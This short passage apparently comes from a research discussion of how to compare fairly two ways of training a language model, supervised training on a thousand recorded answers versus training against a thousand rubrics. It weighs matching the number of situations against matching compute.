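The hardest part would be deciding how much training each route should get for a fair comparison. A thousand recorded answers are a fixed amount of text, but a model trained against a thousand rubrics writes many answers for each one and learns from all of them. If both routes used the same number of situations, the rubric route would therefore use far more computing. Matching the computing instead would mean repeating the recorded answers until the model had memorised them. Researchers would probably have to run both versions to see whether the ranking of the routes changed.
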